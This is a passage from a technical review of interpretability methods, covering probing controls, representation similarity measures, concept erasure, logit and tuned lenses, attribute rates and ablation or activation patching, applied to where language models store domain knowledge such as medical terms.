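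Control tasks can also test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a chain of reasoning would recover the answer. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting the state's position. One control gave each position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B.

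A domain study can similarly shuffle labels within each dataset instead of within each position. This shows how much the probe gains from recognising the dataset, provided each dataset contains both medical and legal texts. If each dataset covers only one field, all its labels are identical and shuffling doesn't change them.

### Which layers usually score best

A peak in the middle layers is common for many kinds of information. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used each layer's hidden states as text embeddings in 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the model's training task. *Uncovering the Latent Potential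 of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) describes related work in which shallow layers were enough for simple tasks, while complex tasks required deeper layers. A model should therefore be able to recognise a field from its vocabulary at an earlier layer than it can recall a fact about that field.

In two exceptions, the best layer was at or near the end of the model. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) used each of three layers of a small model to group newsgroup posts by topic. The purity of the groups (how far each one consists of posts on a single topic) was 0.501 for the middle layer, 0.512 at three quarters of the depth and 0.520 for the last layer. In the study of medical exam questions, the best layer for Llama-3-8B was 29 of 32. The differences between layers are small in both cases, but they show that the best depth depends on the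 model and the task. If a medical probe peaks at layer 16, that is little evidence that the layer is specific to medicine unless probes for other fields peak at other layers.

### Measures that need no classifier

Researchers can also check directly whether hidden states from one domain lie close together. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its domain and b its average distance to those in the nearest other domain. The silhouette score is

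s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

and ranges from −1 to 1. If a is 4 and b is 5, the score is 0.2. If every distance is ten times as large in a later layer, the score is still 0.2, but the gap between a and b has grown from 1 to 10. A plot of raw distances would suggest that the domains had moved apart.

Hidden states tend to get longer with depth because each layer adds vectors to the residual stream. For example, adding a vector of length 3 at right angles to one of length 4 gives a vector of length 5. Scaling all the vectors by the same factor doesn't change cosine similarity or the silhouette score, but a few dimensions with very large values can still dominate both measures. Rescaling each dimension within each layer reduces this problem.

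Measures of dispersion describe how spread out the activations are. The most direct one takes the d numbers in a hidden state h, with mean μ, and calculates their variance:

σ² = ‖h‖²/d − μ²

When the mean is close to zero, the standard deviation σ is approximately the length of the vector divided by √d, so it contains no information about direction. For example, the vectors (2, −2, 2, −2) and (2, 2, −2, −2) are at right angles to each other, but both have a standard deviation of 2.

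Skean and colleagues use an entropy that removes the effect of overall scale. They take the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between a text's token vectors, divide them by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and calculate −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. A low value means that the tokens vary along only a few directions, but a single long vector can also cause one. For example, if the first token's vector has length 100 and eleven other tokens have vectors of length 10, all at right angles, the first token accounts for 90% of the eigenvalue sum. In decoder models, the entropy dips strongly in the middle layers, so it would be sensible to repeat the calculation without the attention sink.

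SVCCA compares the representations of two models. It first reduces each model's vectors to the directions that hold 99% of the variance, then finds the combinations of directions that correlate best between the models and averages their correlations. The overall scale of the vectors does not affect the score. Zhao and colleagues used SVCCA to compare a BERT model trained on Amazon reviews from five product categories with models each trained on a single category. They took a high score as a sign that the mixed model had stored information specific to that category.

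For book reviews, the score was 0.428 higher at the embeddings than at the last layer. Depth alone can lower the score, since pairs of models with random weights also showed a gap of 0.139, about a third as large. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mixed model keeps more domain-specific information in its lower layers. But the two models started from identical weights, so the embeddings could also have scored high because they changed less during training. Some of the similarity probably also concerns English in general.

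Zhao and colleagues also compared the models on individual words. At the last layer, wider mixed models were more similar to the book model on words specific to books, and less similar on general words. They suggest that a large enough model builds separate representations for each domain. However, the median frequency was 43 for the book words and 1,440 for the general words, so the difference may be due to frequency. They found broadly similar trends in health guides from WikiHow, but this does not rule out frequency as the cause.

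### The Microsoft study of domain trajectories

In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states reveal the domain of a question before the model starts to answer. They used four generative models (Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B) and DeBERTa, an encoder that reads text in both directions. They calculated the standard deviation of the last token's hidden state at every layer and called the resulting curves "latent domain-related trajectories".

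The main set contained 7,358 questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities from the MMLU benchmark. A second set drew on one other source per domain: GSM8K for mathematics, MedMCQA for medicine, CaseHOLD for law and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for the humanities. The researchers ran 5,000 samples from each set.

In the generative models, the standard deviation generally rose with depth and the curves of different domains separated, though only law stood out at first glance in Llama2-7B, and mathematics and medicine were especially close in Gemma-2B. DeBERTa showed no clear pattern. The researchers interpret the rise as growing sensitivity to the characteristics of each dataset, but the standard deviation is closely related to the length of the hidden state vector, so the rise may only show that the residual stream vectors get longer with depth. Even a constant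 difference of 2% between two domains would widen on the plot from 0.02 to 0.2 if the standard deviation rose from 1 to 10.

Each domain in the second set has only one source, so differences between domains cannot be separated from differences in format. GSM8K consists of short word problems and CaseHOLD of long excerpts from court opinions. The prompts also end differently, for example with "A:" in GSM8K and "Answer:" in MMLU. Since the study uses the vector at the last token, this difference alone could change the vector's length. The MMLU questions are better evidence because they share a format, although the study does not match the questions for length.

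The study's best evidence is a further test with three or four datasets per domain and varied prompts. In Phi-3-mini, the curves for different datasets in a domain varied up to layer 16, especially in law, and were stable after that. This makes it less likely that a single dataset produced the pattern. But the comparison relies on plots of one number per layer, and the study does not measure whether datasets from the same domain are closer to each other than to datasets from different domains. Training a linear probe on some datasets and testing it on others would have been more informative.

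The curves also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning. The researchers compared Phi-3-mini with public versions trained on mathematics, medicine and emotional content, and Llama2-7B with versions for finance, law and medicine. The curves for the medical and emotional versions of Phi-3-mini looked like rescaled copies of the original curves, while those for the medical version of Llama2-7B overlapped more between domains. The researchers had no control over how these versions were trained. The curves' persistence fits the idea that domain differences come from pretraining, but it would also fit a stable response to format.

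Finally, the researchers used the hidden states to choose a model for each question. They trained a small neural network on 4,000 MMLU questions to predict a question's domain from the hidden states of all of Phi-3-mini's layers. The network sent mathematics questions to the mathematics version, biomedical questions to the medical version, and the rest to the original model. The baseline always used the model assigned to the dataset's domain.

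| Dataset | Assigned model | Choice based on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.683 | 0.665 |
| GSM8K | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| MATH | 0.057 | 0.144 |
| MedMCQA | 0.258 | 0.270 |
| USMLE | 0.228 | 0.241 |
| CaseHOLD | 0.487 | 0.492 |
| Average | 0.352 | 0.395 |

The reported improvement of 12.3% is relative and amounts to 4.3 percentage points, about 95% of which comes from the two mathematics datasets. If the classifier had recognised every GSM8K question as mathematics, it would have sent them all to the mathematics version and scored 0.400. It scored 0.560 because it sent many of them to a different model, which answered them better. The gain therefore does not show that the hidden states identify the domain well. A DeBERTa classifier scored 0.395 on GSM8K, as we would expect if it recognised nearly all the questions as mathematics. The comparison also lacks a baseline in which the original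 Phi-3-mini answers every question, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They removed that information from BERT's hidden states and checked whether its word predictions got worse. To do this, they trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows three of the six properties. Without any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

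| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe found the starts of phrases far better than chance, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used it in earlier layers, since this test altered only the final hidden states.

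The researchers then removed each property from one layer at a time. Probes could read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing this information from layer 11 of 12 lowered BERT's accuracy the most, by 41 points. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, layer 3 and its neighbours mattered most, along with layer 12. So the most important layer depends on the task, even for the same property and model.

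Their method often removed much more than the property. For grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random directions also ruined the predictions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties they tested. With two newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points with the newer methods, compared with 21 points with the old one.

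One of the newer methods is *LEACE* (2023), which relies on a simple result. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if all classes have the same average hidden state. If medical terms average 3 along some direction and other terms average 1, shifting both groups to an average of 2 removes the information that a linear probe could use. LEACE calculates the smallest change that makes the averages equal in every direction:

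r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W rescales the data to vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that differs between classes, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For two classes, such as medical and non-medical, this removes a single direction.

In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE also had the largest effect at layer 11, although probes identify parts of speech most accurately from earlier layers. LEACE is precise enough to use on every layer of a large decoder. Erasing part-of-speech information throughout LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

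Erasing a property from one layer may not be enough, because later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. LEACE therefore has to be fitted to each layer in order, with the property already erased from the earlier layers. LEACE also removes only linear information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the property. The model's own MLP blocks are nonlinear, so they might recover it too.

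A researcher could apply this to domains by erasing the difference between medical and non-medical terms at layer 20 and comparing the effect with that of erasing a random direction. If medical answers get worse and legal ones don't, the model uses the erased information at layer 20 or later, though an earlier layer may have produced it. The erasure could leave the model's knowledge of a specific term, such as "hydromyelia", intact. Testing for that knowledge requires labels that differ between medical terms, such as the organ each disease affects.

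## Decoding hidden states into words at each layer

A probe can only find properties that the researcher has labelled in advance. Decoding a hidden state into words avoids this restriction. The model already has an output matrix that turns its last hidden state into a score for every token. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this matrix to any of them and read off the highest-scoring words.

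### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). For a hidden state h, it calculates

softmax(W · norm(h))

where W is the output matrix and norm is the normalisation that the model applies after its last layer. The final hidden state is h plus everything the later layers add to it, so the logit lens shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing.

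In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the early layers decoded to nonsense or words of roughly the right type. By the middle layers, decoding often gave a good guess, which the later layers refined. Nostalgebraist suggests that decoding works because each layer adds to a running sum, so the layers tend to keep the same directions for the same things unless there is a reason to switch.

The normalisation is easy to leave out, but omitting it can change the result. In Llama-type models, it divides a vector by the root mean square of its components, then multiplies each component by a learned gain. For example, if the hidden state is (6, 2) and the output matrix has the rows (1, 0) for "the" and (0.2, 1) for "spinal", then without normalisation "the" scores 6 and "spinal" scores 3.2. Dividing by the root mean square, 4.47, lowers the scores to 1.34 and 0.72. The order stays the same, but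 "the" is now 1.9 times as probable as "spinal" instead of 16 times. Applying gains of 0.1 and 1 then changes the scores to 0.13 and 0.47, which puts "spinal" first.

Leaving out the division therefore distorts the probabilities, and the distortion grows with depth because the hidden states' norms increase. Leaving out the gains can change which words rank highest, especially if a few dimensions hold very large values.

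A word that is missing from the top of the list may still be present in the hidden state. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which "when people say plasma" appears twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it. In many cases, the lens ranked a position's own input word in the hundreds or thousands, too low to appear in a list of the top 50.

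### Correcting the early layers with a tuned lens

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token. For example, at "elia", the last token of "hydromyelia", such a lens would return "elia".

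They also compared the average probability that the lens and the model's final output gave each word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits. The lens therefore gives some words a high probability in a layer regardless of the text, and a medical word could be one of them.

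There are two likely causes. The later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, which the logit lens leaves out. Layers can also represent the same feature along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both:

softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A, which translates the hidden state into the directions used at the end of the model, and its own vector b, which represents the average of the updates that later layers would add. Belrose and colleagues initialize A as the identity matrix and train both A and b on about 66 million tokens to match the model's final output. The resulting predictions were better and less biased in every model family they tested. They also found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's own output, which they tested by removing those directions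 from the model's hidden states.

A tuned lens trained on a general model also works on its fine-tuned versions. When Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, the lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than one trained for Vicuna. A researcher comparing a general model with a medical version fine-tuned from it can therefore use the same lens for both, so the comparison isn't affected by differences between separately trained lenses.

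The tuned lens is less suited to studying domain terms because it learns to predict the next word. In "The scan showed hydromyelia, a disorder of the", a comma follows the term, so a good tuned lens should show a comma at "elia", perhaps above "spinal" and "cord". It is more useful at the final "the", where it can show how early the answer "spinal" becomes predictable. Even there, the matrix A may perform some of the computation that later layers normally perform. If "spinal" appears at layer 8, a linear calculation can predict it from that layer's hidden state, but the model itself may not have computed it yet.

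### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the trained translation with a measurement of how the model responds to small changes. They change the hidden state at one layer slightly and calculate how the final hidden states change, at the same position and at later ones. Averaged over many prompts and positions, these effects form a matrix J, the mean Jacobian. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives the formula for the lens as

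softmax(W · norm(Jh))

*U-Space* (2026) explains that the logit lens amounts to using the identity matrix in place of J. If moving the hidden state by 0.1 along some direction moves the final state by 0.05 towards "spinal" on average, the lens that uses J counts 4 units along that direction as 2 units towards "spinal".

This suits domain terms better than predicting the next word, because a term may influence a word that comes much later. Barez and colleagues also note that the directions the lens finds are useful for interventions, while those from the logit and tuned lenses mostly are not. The lens can decode both single hidden states and directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) decodes a direction by ranking words according to how closely their lens vectors match it. A researcher could decode the average difference between medical and legal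 terms in the same way.

The Jacobian lens still decodes into single tokens. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a researcher who sees only "photo" cannot tell that it belongs to "photoperiodism". "Hyd" is ambiguous in the same way. Averaging the Jacobian adds another source of error. By Stein's lemma, the mean Jacobian would be the best linear predictor of the final state if hidden states were normally distributed, but *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that they are far from normal, because a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

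Gurnee and colleagues place what they call the model's workspace between 38% and 92% of its depth, or roughly layers 12 to 29 of a 32-layer model. The lens may therefore be a poor way to tell whether an early layer, such as layer 3, handles medical terms. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the lens limited but useful, for example for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour. It makes sense to run the logit lens as well and check which of the two better predicts the output of the model being studied.

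### Decoding into sentences

Natural-language autoencoders describe a hidden state in sentences instead of single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first receives a hidden state and writes a short description z. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the hidden state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as the average of

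1 − cos(reconstruction from z, h)

A description that contains no information about the hidden state gives a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training.

But *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the objective does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and a false detail may barely lower the training score. Suppose a hidden state consists of 4 units for "text about a disease" and 1 unit for "affects the spine". If the description gets the topic right but names the heart, and the heart's direction is at right angles to the spine's, the cosine similarity is still 16/17, or 0.94, even though the description is wrong about the only fact of interest.

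In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal knowledge a model hides, a misleading hint it followed, or something it made up. Performance improved on every test early in training, but further training made it worse on some, so a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. They also developed extensions that use several layers and positions and make fewer false claims.

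Comparing layers is also difficult because the model that writes the descriptions has medical knowledge of its own. If it can identify the word "hydromyelia" from a hidden state, it could add "a disorder of the spinal cord" even if the model under study had not yet retrieved this. Decoding the token embeddings or layer 1 as a control would show how much the describing model adds. If the control description already mentions the spinal cord, the same mention at layer 12 is weak evidence that the model under study has retrieved this fact by then.

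### The attribute rate

To compare layers, the researcher needs to turn lists of decoded words into numbers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the attribute rate for this purpose. If T is the set of top words decoded from a term's hidden state and A is a list of words related to the term,

attribute rate = 100 · |T ∩ A| / |T|

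where |T| is the number of words in T, usually 50, and |T ∩ A| is the number that also appear in A.

Suppose the top ten words at "elia" are "spinal", "cord", "fluid", "brain", "nerve", "patient", "surgery", "water", "city" and "blue", and the first seven are on the list for hydromyelia. The attribute rate is then 70%. If "fluid", "patient" and "surgery" are also on the list for cardiomyopathy, the attribute rate for that list is 30%. The 40-point difference is better evidence of knowledge about hydromyelia than the 70% rate, because words like "patient" fit any disease.

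Geva and colleagues built their lists from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject. Removing common words and very short tokens left about 1,100 tokens per subject. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 50 tokens drawn at random would include about one from the list. A longer list can only raise the rate, so rates from studies with different lists are hard to compare.

### How GPT-2 and GPT-J recall a fact

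Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the remaining words express the relation. They tested GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly.

They first asked when information from the subject and the relation reaches the last position, where the model makes its prediction. To find out, they used attention knockout, which blocks a chosen position from receiving information from another. For every head in the chosen layers, it adds minus infinity to the attention score between the two positions before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens.

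In the earlier example of a single head, blocking all three pieces of "hydromyelia" sets their weights to zero. Because the remaining weights must add up to 1, the opening token's weight rises from 0.61 to 0.80 and that of "disorder" from 0.08 to 0.11. Blocking the term therefore also makes the head copy more from the other tokens, so it is useful to compare the result with that of blocking ordinary words.

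If only one layer were blocked, information could still move in the layer before or after, so Geva and colleagues blocked 9 neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. This makes the method less precise, because a peak at layer 30 of GPT-2 implicates a group of layers around it, not layer 30 alone. Information can also reach another token in an earlier layer and move on from there.

Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the relation lowered it by 35% to 45% and had its largest effect in earlier layers, even when the relation came after the subject in the prompt.

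Part of these effects comes from the first token. When Geva and colleagues left attention to it intact, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, and the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5–20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks remained, but if a study blocks attention to a domain term at the start of a prompt, part of the drop it measures will come from losing the attention sink.

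#### Early MLP blocks enrich the subject

Geva and colleagues then decoded the hidden state at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", layer 40 of GPT-2 gave words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". The attribute rate at this token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at the other positions they tested. The averaged embeddings of the subject's tokens scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related words appeared during processing.

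To find their source, the researchers zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLP blocks at this position and measured the attribute rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Zeroing early MLP blocks lowered the rate by about 88%, so a rate of 50% would fall to 6%. Zeroing attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. The researchers call this process subject enrichment.

This is causal evidence that early MLP blocks produce the related words, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on them. To test whether it does, the researchers gave the later attention layers the subject's hidden state from before the enrichment. The attention layers then produced the answer up to 50% less often.

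#### Later attention extracts the answer

Geva and colleagues decoded what each layer's attention added at the last position. They counted an extraction when the top word was the model's eventual answer. The table shows the percentage of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer.

| Component decoded and positions blocked | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
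| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, all other positions blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, only the subject's last token and the last position left | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLP blocks, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Blocking the subject cut extractions by more than half in both models. Leaving only the subject's last token and the last position unblocked preserved about two thirds of extractions in GPT-2 but fewer than half in GPT-J, so the other positions also matter. MLP blocks also produced the answer for many prompts, though less often than attention.

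When the researchers decoded the subject's hidden state in GPT-2, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, but it ranked first in the attention output, so attention was not simply copying the subject's top word. For 30% of GPT-2's extractions and 39% of GPT-J's, they found a head whose value and output matrices link one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2, for example, links "iPod" to "Apple". Some of the knowledge may therefore be in the attention heads as well as the MLP blocks.

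By the same mechanism, in the sentence about hydromyelia, early MLP blocks would add words related to the spine at "elia", the phrase "a disorder of the" would set which information is needed at the final position, and later attention would pick out "spinal". Enrichment and extraction happen in different layers and at different positions, so it would be a mistake to look for a single "medical layer".

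Geva and colleagues did not test medical terms, and the mechanism may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP blocks matter most in GPT-type models but found that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in Qwen-type models. A researcher should therefore repeat the knockouts on the model being studied before assuming that its early MLP blocks enrich medical terms.

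### Attribute rates after training on a new field

In June 2025, the first version of the paper by Sharma and colleagues applied the attribute rate to domain training. They further trained GPT-2 XL, the same 48-layer model, on artificial intelligence research, on texts about culture and the humanities, or on both in sequence. For each keyword from their pipeline, they decoded every layer and compared the top 50 words with a list of about 1,200 related tokens.

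The attribute rates were between 70% and 90%, far above the values in Geva and colleagues' study. Sharma and colleagues say this is because their lists contain the most frequent tokens from many sentences about each keyword, which they regard as more relevant than tokens from Wikipedia. But the list for "machine learning" also contains general words such as "used", "model" and "problem", and the lists for "reinforcement learning" and "policy optimization" start with the same fifteen tokens. A high rate may therefore show that the model produces the general vocabulary of research papers. Scoring each keyword against the lists of other keywords and other fields would test this.

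Training on artificial intelligence research raised the attribute rate and the total probability of the related words, and further training on culture lowered both slightly. The largest percentage changes were in the early and middle layers, and the probability of the related words fell from layer 30 onward. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the early-to-middle layers are important for extracting knowledge, while later layers mainly predict the next word.

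Sharma and colleagues use "extraction" for something closer to what Geva and colleagues call enrichment. Geva and colleagues use "extraction" for the later step in which attention takes one particular answer from the subject. Sharma and colleagues gave the model only a keyword such as "machine learning", so the keyword's last token was also the end of the prompt, and there was no relation to select one attribute over another. The experiment could show related words building up, but not how the model extracts an answer.

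#### The fall from layer 30

Sharma and colleagues attribute the fall to the form of the input. After a bare keyword, the next word is likely to be "is" or "are", so these words gain probability at the expense of the related ones. In another experiment that supports this explanation, they gave the model about 3,000 unfinished sentences and tracked the probability of the correct technical term rather than related words. That probability kept rising through most of the later layers and dipped slightly only at the last one.

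A fall in probability does not necessarily mean the model has lost the information. Suppose related words fill 40 of the top 50 places and have a total probability of 0.6. In a later layer, "is" and "are" might take 0.9 of the probability and push only two related words out of the top 50. The total probability of the related words would drop below 0.1, but the attribute rate would only fall from 80% to 76%.

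The bare keyword probably doesn't fully explain a fall in the attribute rate itself. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state at the end of "Beats Music" is the same whether or not "is owned by" follows. Many of Geva and colleagues' prompts began with the subject, so the model was predicting a function word at that position too, yet their attribute rate for the same model kept rising. The studies differ in their subjects, word lists and methods of decoding the hidden states.

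Sharma and colleagues added a normalisation step that they say the original method lacked. Without it, the total probability of the related words dropped abruptly in the last layers, and adding it made the curve smoother. The abrupt drop is weak evidence of how the model processes a field, because the size of a vector strongly affects the probabilities, as the example with "the" and "spinal" showed. The smoother curve is more trustworthy because the model applies the same kind of normalisation before its own prediction, but it still has the logit lens's problems in early layers.

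#### Changes in the early and middle layers

Which layers change most also depends on the measure. Sharma and colleagues divided the increase in each layer by the value after training. If training raises the probability of the related words from 0.01 to 0.02 in an early layer, the change counts as 50%. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 in a later layer is ten times as large but counts as only 20%. When they instead tracked the rank of the correct term in unfinished sentences, it changed substantially only in the later layers.

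A change at layer 20 may also have started in an earlier layer or outside the layers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output scores, so further training can change the decoded words by changing this matrix, even if no layer has learned anything new. Decoding both models with the original matrix would help separate changes in the matrix from changes in the layers.

The study did not intervene on any layer. It suggests that future work could freeze the layers it identified, but provides no evidence that those layers are necessary for the improvement.

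The later version of the paper drops the claims about layers from its abstract and main text. It uses the attribute rate only at the last layer, as a baseline for the new benchmark. The rate did not track the reference benchmark when the researchers further trained Llama2-7B in twelve successive stages, just as it had not for the separately trained copies. The appendix still includes an explanation of the attribute rate, examples of the word lists, and last-layer results for GPT-2 XL. In those results, models whose training ended with artificial intelligence research scored higher than those whose training ended with materials science, so the measure may work for some models and not for others.

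A direct test of the original claim would be to copy the trained model's layers 1–24 into one copy of the original GPT-2 XL and its layers 25–48 into another, then see which hybrid better completes the unfinished sentences.

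## Testing a layer's causal role by intervention

To find out whether an answer depends on a layer, a researcher has to change something inside the model and measure how the answer changes. The procedures differ in how much they change at once and how many runs they take. For the eleven-token sentence about hydromyelia, in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, removing each layer in turn takes 32 runs. Ablating each head and MLP block takes 1,056, and patching each of them separately at every position takes 11,616. It makes sense to start with the procedures that take the fewest runs and use the others only on the layers that still look interesting.

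### Removing a whole layer

Removing layer 20 means passing its input on unchanged, so that h₂₀ = h₁₉. If the lead of "spinal" over "heart" then falls from 4 to 1, the layer was necessary for most of that lead. The test removes all of the layer's heads and its MLP block at every position, so it cannot show which component or position mattered.

Removing random layers is a fair comparison only if those layers are at a similar depth to the one being tested. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers at a time from Qwen3.5-0.8B and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. One set included layer 0 and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the sets without it averaged about 350. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, similarly note that the first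 MLP block of GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. Removing layer 20 would look harmless compared with removing a random set that includes layer 0, so layers 18, 19, 21 and 22 are a better comparison.

### Ablating a head or an MLP block

Ablation replaces the output of a single component, and the researcher must choose the replacement. Suppose an MLP block writes 12 units along some direction when the text is medical and 10 units on average over all texts. Zero ablation removes all 12 units, including the 10 that are unrelated to medicine and that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation inserts the average of 10 and so removes only the 2 units that set medical text apart. Resample ablation inserts the output from another text, perhaps 9 units from a football report or 11 from a contract. The result depends on which text is used, so a stable average requires several texts.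 McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 other prompts for each ablation in *The Hydra Effect* and still found substantial variation between them.

Zero ablation is the easiest method to implement, but its results are the hardest to interpret because it can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes it as out of distribution by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since an output of zero has no special meaning in the model.

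Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula that shows how far an ablation goes. Take a component's value on a prompt and on a matching prompt with a different answer. If m is the average of these two values, Δ is the value on the other prompt minus the value on the original, and v is the value the researcher inserts, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 puts it midway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the value from the other prompt. For example, a neuron might have a value of 5 for hydromyelia and 3 for cardiomyopathy, so m is 4 and Δ is −2. Zero ablation, which sets the neuron to 0, is then a dose of −4. It pushes the neuron well past its value for cardiomyopathy instead of removing the difference between the diseases. Replacing the value with a mean of 4.2 would give a dose of 0.2, which is close to the midpoint.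 But even mean ablation can give a large dose if the two prompts produce almost the same value.

#### Where to cut out a head

A researcher ablating one head also has to zero its output before the layer mixes the heads together. The layer joins the heads' outputs into one long vector, and the mixing happens when it multiplies this vector by the output matrix. Suppose head 1 contributes (2, 6) to the layer's output and head 2 contributes (2, −1), for a total of (4, 5). Zeroing head 1's part of the vector before the multiplication leaves (2, −1), which is head 2's contribution alone. Zeroing the first number of the total instead leaves (0, 5), which still includes most of head 1's contribution and has lost part of head 2's.

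Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and measured its consequences. The test used GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and a copying task in which the model is given four words, then the first three again, and must predict the fourth. For each head, Huang recorded how much ablation lowered the log probability of the correct word. The effects measured with the faulty and correct code were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. Head rankings from the faulty code are therefore close to worthless. A short automated test can catch the error by checking that the ablation changes only the intended part of the output matrix's input.

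In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) score each attention head by how much removing it raises the model's loss on reasoning problems. Some ablations caused very large losses on a few examples, so they split the examples into three or five groups and took the median of the groups' averages. In a study of medical terms, a few such examples could easily make one head look like the most important in the model.

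### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching inserts a value from a carefully chosen prompt instead of zero or an average. The clean prompt might be "The scan showed hydromyelia, a disorder of the", and the corrupted prompt might replace "hydromyelia" with "cardiomyopathy". The two terms should have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. The researcher runs both prompts, saves their internal states, and then repeats the corrupted run with one state copied from the clean run.

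If LD is the score of "spinal" minus the score of "heart", the normalised patching effect is

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

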